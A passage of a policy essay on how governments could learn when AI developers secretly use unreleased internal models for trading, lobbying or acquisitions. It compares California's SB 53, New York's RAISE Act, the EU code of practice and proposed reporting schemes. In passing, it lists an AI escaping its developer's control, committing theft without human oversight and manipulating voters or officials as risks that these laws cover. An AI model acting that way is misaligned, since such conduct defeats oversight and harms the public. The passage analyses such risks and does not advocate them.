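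A 3% chance that a suspicion is correct is too low to justify a subpoena. But there are so few leading developers that a regulator could ask all of them the same questions.

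## Whether direct reporting by AI developers would do better

California requires the largest AI developers to report on risks from their internal models every three months, and New York will from January 2027. Officials could learn from such a report that an unreleased model exists, which developers don't have to disclose in trade, donation or merger filings. But these laws deal with models that might kill people or escape human control. A developer could obey them without revealing that it was using a model to trade, lobby or choose companies to buy.

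### What current laws require

| Law | Who receives information on internal use | How often | Does it cover use for the company's own gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Only if the use creates a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months | Only if the use creates a catastrophic risk |
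| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | When the developer adopts or changes its safety framework, and after serious incidents | Partly, because the code covers large-scale manipulation |

California's SB 53 puts this duty on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with less computing is not covered, however good it is. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper, and both states keep the reports confidential. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

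Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things. These include helping someone build a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, and committing theft without meaningful human oversight. A trading system that lawfully earned $2 billion would not qualify, though one that stole that much by itself might. A federal law could have the same limit, since *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage.

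The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use, so Kwon and Casper think it probably applies to most internal models that developers use there. A voluntary code of practice sets out duties for the most capable models. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office detailed reports on models they put on the market. For purely internal models, they mainly send a high-level description of their safety procedures.

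The code comes closer to addressing power than the American laws do. Signatories must assess whether a model could manipulate large populations or important decision-makers, which might cover a secret campaign to influence voters or ministers. It has no similar requirement for trading or acquisitions. The AI Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ training operations. This notice could reveal a model before its release, though a developer could argue that the duty doesn't apply to a model it runs only in California and never plans to offer in Europe.

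### Gaps in the reports on internal use

Kwon and Casper reviewed these laws in January 2026 and found that all of them could fail to cover internal models, partly because their wording is vague. Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. If five traders gave a model control of a $5 billion portfolio, that might not count as extensive use, because only five people would be using it.

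Internal models also change more often than companies report on them. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable. But the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose, and it may have judged each one minor.

The states also have no independent way to check what developers tell them, and they get only summaries, without the underlying test results. New York will require large developers to register, so it will know who they are but not which models they run internally. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go further and let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the models themselves. But its main sanction is a ban on release, which wouldn't deter a developer that planned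 to keep its model private.

Kwon and Casper suggest that reporting duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, rather than on whether the company calls it research. That would cover a model running a trading desk. A threshold based on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless uses and miss those that need little computing.

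Legislators may not go that far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign laws up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while milder ones that match existing industry practice passed. California can still decide some of how its law works in practice, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to affect AI policy elsewhere.

### A quarterly report on automated research

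In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a disclosure framework that would require major developers to report whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, a White House task force was working out how the government should deal with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

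ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had already described a system of this kind in August, borrowing from the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. The system would require a confidential quarterly report from any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would also have four business days to report a material change in the share of their research done by AI.

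The reports would rely on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing used for autonomous AI work and the share of that work that a person reviews. Developers' estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, would only supplement these figures. The public would get summaries on safety and oversight, plus an annual report combining information from all the developers.

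ARI's system would help most to identify the cause, the part of the five-part test that existing filings handle worst. If AI suddenly began to do much more of a developer's research, officials would have good reason to ask which model was doing it. The four-day deadline would also be far shorter than the 108 days a lobbying report took to appear in the earlier example. But the reports would cover only AI research, so a developer wouldn't have to include the computing it used for trading or political work.

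Other parts of the August plan might fill some of that gap. Developers would have to address harmful manipulation, including large-scale influence operations, in their safety frameworks. A permanent team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the biggest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices. Examiners who spend all year examining a company could hear about a trading project even if no form requires the company to report it.

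### The auditors in the White House accord

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on AI that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, each should also have minimum standards for its safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

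An outside auditor could reduce the reliance on a developer's honesty by checking its claims. But the companies will choose the auditors, the auditors have no deadline, and none of the published commitments requires a company to release the findings. The audits are also about safety, so an auditor who came across a profitable trading system might reasonably consider it outside the job.

The benefit of direct reporting depends on honesty, as the invented filing with a 4% chance of detection illustrates. If an honest direct report raised the chance of revealing the cause from 10% to 60%, the overall chance of detection would rise to 0.8⁴ × 0.6, or about 25%. If a developer with something to hide had only a 50% chance of reporting honestly, the overall chance would be about 14%. An auditor who raised the chance of an honest report to 80% would raise the overall chance to about 20%.

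These gains depend on the report covering the right subject. A regulator could add a question to any of these systems asking whether, in the past three months, the company has used an unreleased model to trade, to influence officials or voters, or to choose acquisitions, and if so, how much computing power it used. None of the laws or proposals described above appears to include that question.

### Mending the older rules instead

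Congress or the agencies could also close gaps in the older rules without creating a new system for AI. Several proposals to do this have had official sponsors, but none has become law.

| Change | Sponsor | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Make investors report very large swap positions promptly | SEC, in December 2021 | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
| Require notice of licence-and-hire deals | FTC and Justice Department, which requested comments in March 2026 | Still under consideration |
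| Make lobbyists name the officials they meet | Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a broad anti-corruption bill of 2018 | Congress never voted on it |
| Count AI work for a campaign as a contribution | No prominent sponsor | No known bill or proposed rule |
| Make companies report how they use AI and how their boards oversee it | The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, in a draft of December 2025 | Rebuffed by the SEC's chair |

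The swap rule would have revealed the developer behind the banks' holdings in the earlier example of a $5 billion stake. In 2022 the SEC also proposed counting some cash-settled derivatives towards the 5% stake that a shareholder must disclose, but the next year it instead issued guidance on when they already count.

Nobody prominent seems to have proposed a rule on AI work for campaigns. The closest efforts concern deceptive content. In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC for a rule on AI-generated deepfakes. The commission declined in September 2024, saying its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of technology. A rule on AI agents that praise a candidate's policies without urging a vote would also face a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) read the reporting rules for independent spending narrowly to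 protect ordinary discussion of political issues.

The SEC seems unlikely to expand company reports soon. Its chair, Paul Atkins, rejected his advisory committee's draft because companies must already disclose their use of AI if it is material (Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). The Macquarie ruling showed that a company under such a duty can still leave a lot undisclosed. The SEC has also formally proposed letting companies report half-yearly, on the same deadlines as now, as O'Melveny explains. Strauss and colleagues also want Congress to reverse the 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting, which would make OpenAI report publicly.

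Fixing the older rules would produce more records, link more of them to the developer and get some of them to officials sooner, but it would do little to show that an unreleased model was behind the activity. Fixing those rules and requiring direct reports would therefore work better together. Officials might learn from a direct report that a developer had an excellent forecasting model, and from a swap report what the developer was betting on.

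### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI has already sued over a different California disclosure law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts the trade-secret claim because a high-level summary rarely gives a rival enough to copy anything. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1984 that trade secrets can be property, but governments may still make some disclosure a condition of doing business.

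Hattingh thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from such challenges because they aim to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage, and because they exempt trade secrets. A law about trading and political influence would lack the first advantage, since a court might find its purpose less urgent, and a trade-secret exemption would weaken the law. If a developer has an unreleased lead, the model's existence may be its most valuable secret, so it might try to use the exemption to withhold what the regulator needed to know. A confidential report with no such exemption would be more useful, and it would do less damage to the secret than publication.

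A developer would have a stronger First Amendment case against having to give its opinion on whether its political work was harmful than against having to report how much computing it used for trading. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Courts are generally more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their business.

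### Cost and false alarms

Direct reporting would cost little compared with the industry's revenue. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls for a law on transparency about automated AI research and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. That annual sum is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. The paper also notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July for the government to build the capacity to control the pace of such research, so at least some of the people who would supply the information want officials to act on it.

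Most inquiries prompted by these reports would be false alarms. Suppose six developers each file four reports a year, and each report from an innocent developer has a 5% chance of prompting an inquiry. There would be about 1.2 false alarms a year. If each developer also had a 1% chance per year of misusing a secret lead, and the reports always revealed it, there would be only 0.06 real cases a year, or one for every twenty false alarms. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a small team could handle the inquiries, since there would be only one or two a year.

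Poor definitions could make the problem much worse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a federal plan that OpenAI published in June for leaving key reporting terms undefined. If a rule required developers to report "significant" progress without defining the word, one developer might report every new model while another reported nothing, and officials would then waste their time on the more open company.

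### Leaks and false reports

A government file on every developer's best internal model would be very valuable to rivals, foreign spies and investors. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' results before publication. Traders made at least $4.1 million from the information, according to SEC charges brought in 2019. ARI would exempt its reports from freedom-of-information requests and require strict security. Kwon and Casper point to banking, nuclear power and medicine as industries where regulators handle secrets. Regulators could also limit the damage from a leak by collecting less, since they would need to know that a model exists, roughly how good it is and what it is for, but not how the developer built it.

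A developer required to report could still lie, but a false answer to a federal agency can be a crime, while silence about a good model is usually lawful. An employee who knew the truth would then have a clear violation to report, which they may not have today. ARI would add penalties for knowingly false statements, protect whistleblowers, and promise not to punish a developer solely for a truthful report.

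California's version, SB 53, is weaker. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes. The law's new whistleblower protections mainly cover staff who work on serious safety risks, so an analyst on a secret trading team might not qualify.

### A government that could misuse the reports

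The objection I find hardest to answer is that officials might use the information to gain power themselves. An administration that knew which developer was ahead could demand early access for its own purposes, or protect a friendly company and threaten the others. The government already has considerable power over releases. In June, export controls on Anthropic kept two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

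The government has also been secretive about its own rules. It finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had access to it. Jay Clayton, a former head of the SEC who now oversees the US intelligence agencies, chairs the task force that agreed the audit deadlines.

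A confidential report to the executive branch would give little protection if a developer and senior officials were working together. Sending it to more than one independent body would help. State laws already partly do this. California's governor and the president may belong to different parties, and SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature. Congress could also require federal officials to share the reports with leaders of both parties, as it does for covert operations. Presidents can limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight members of Congress, four from each party. A similar arrangement for AI would keep the group small and make it harder for one party to hide what it knew.
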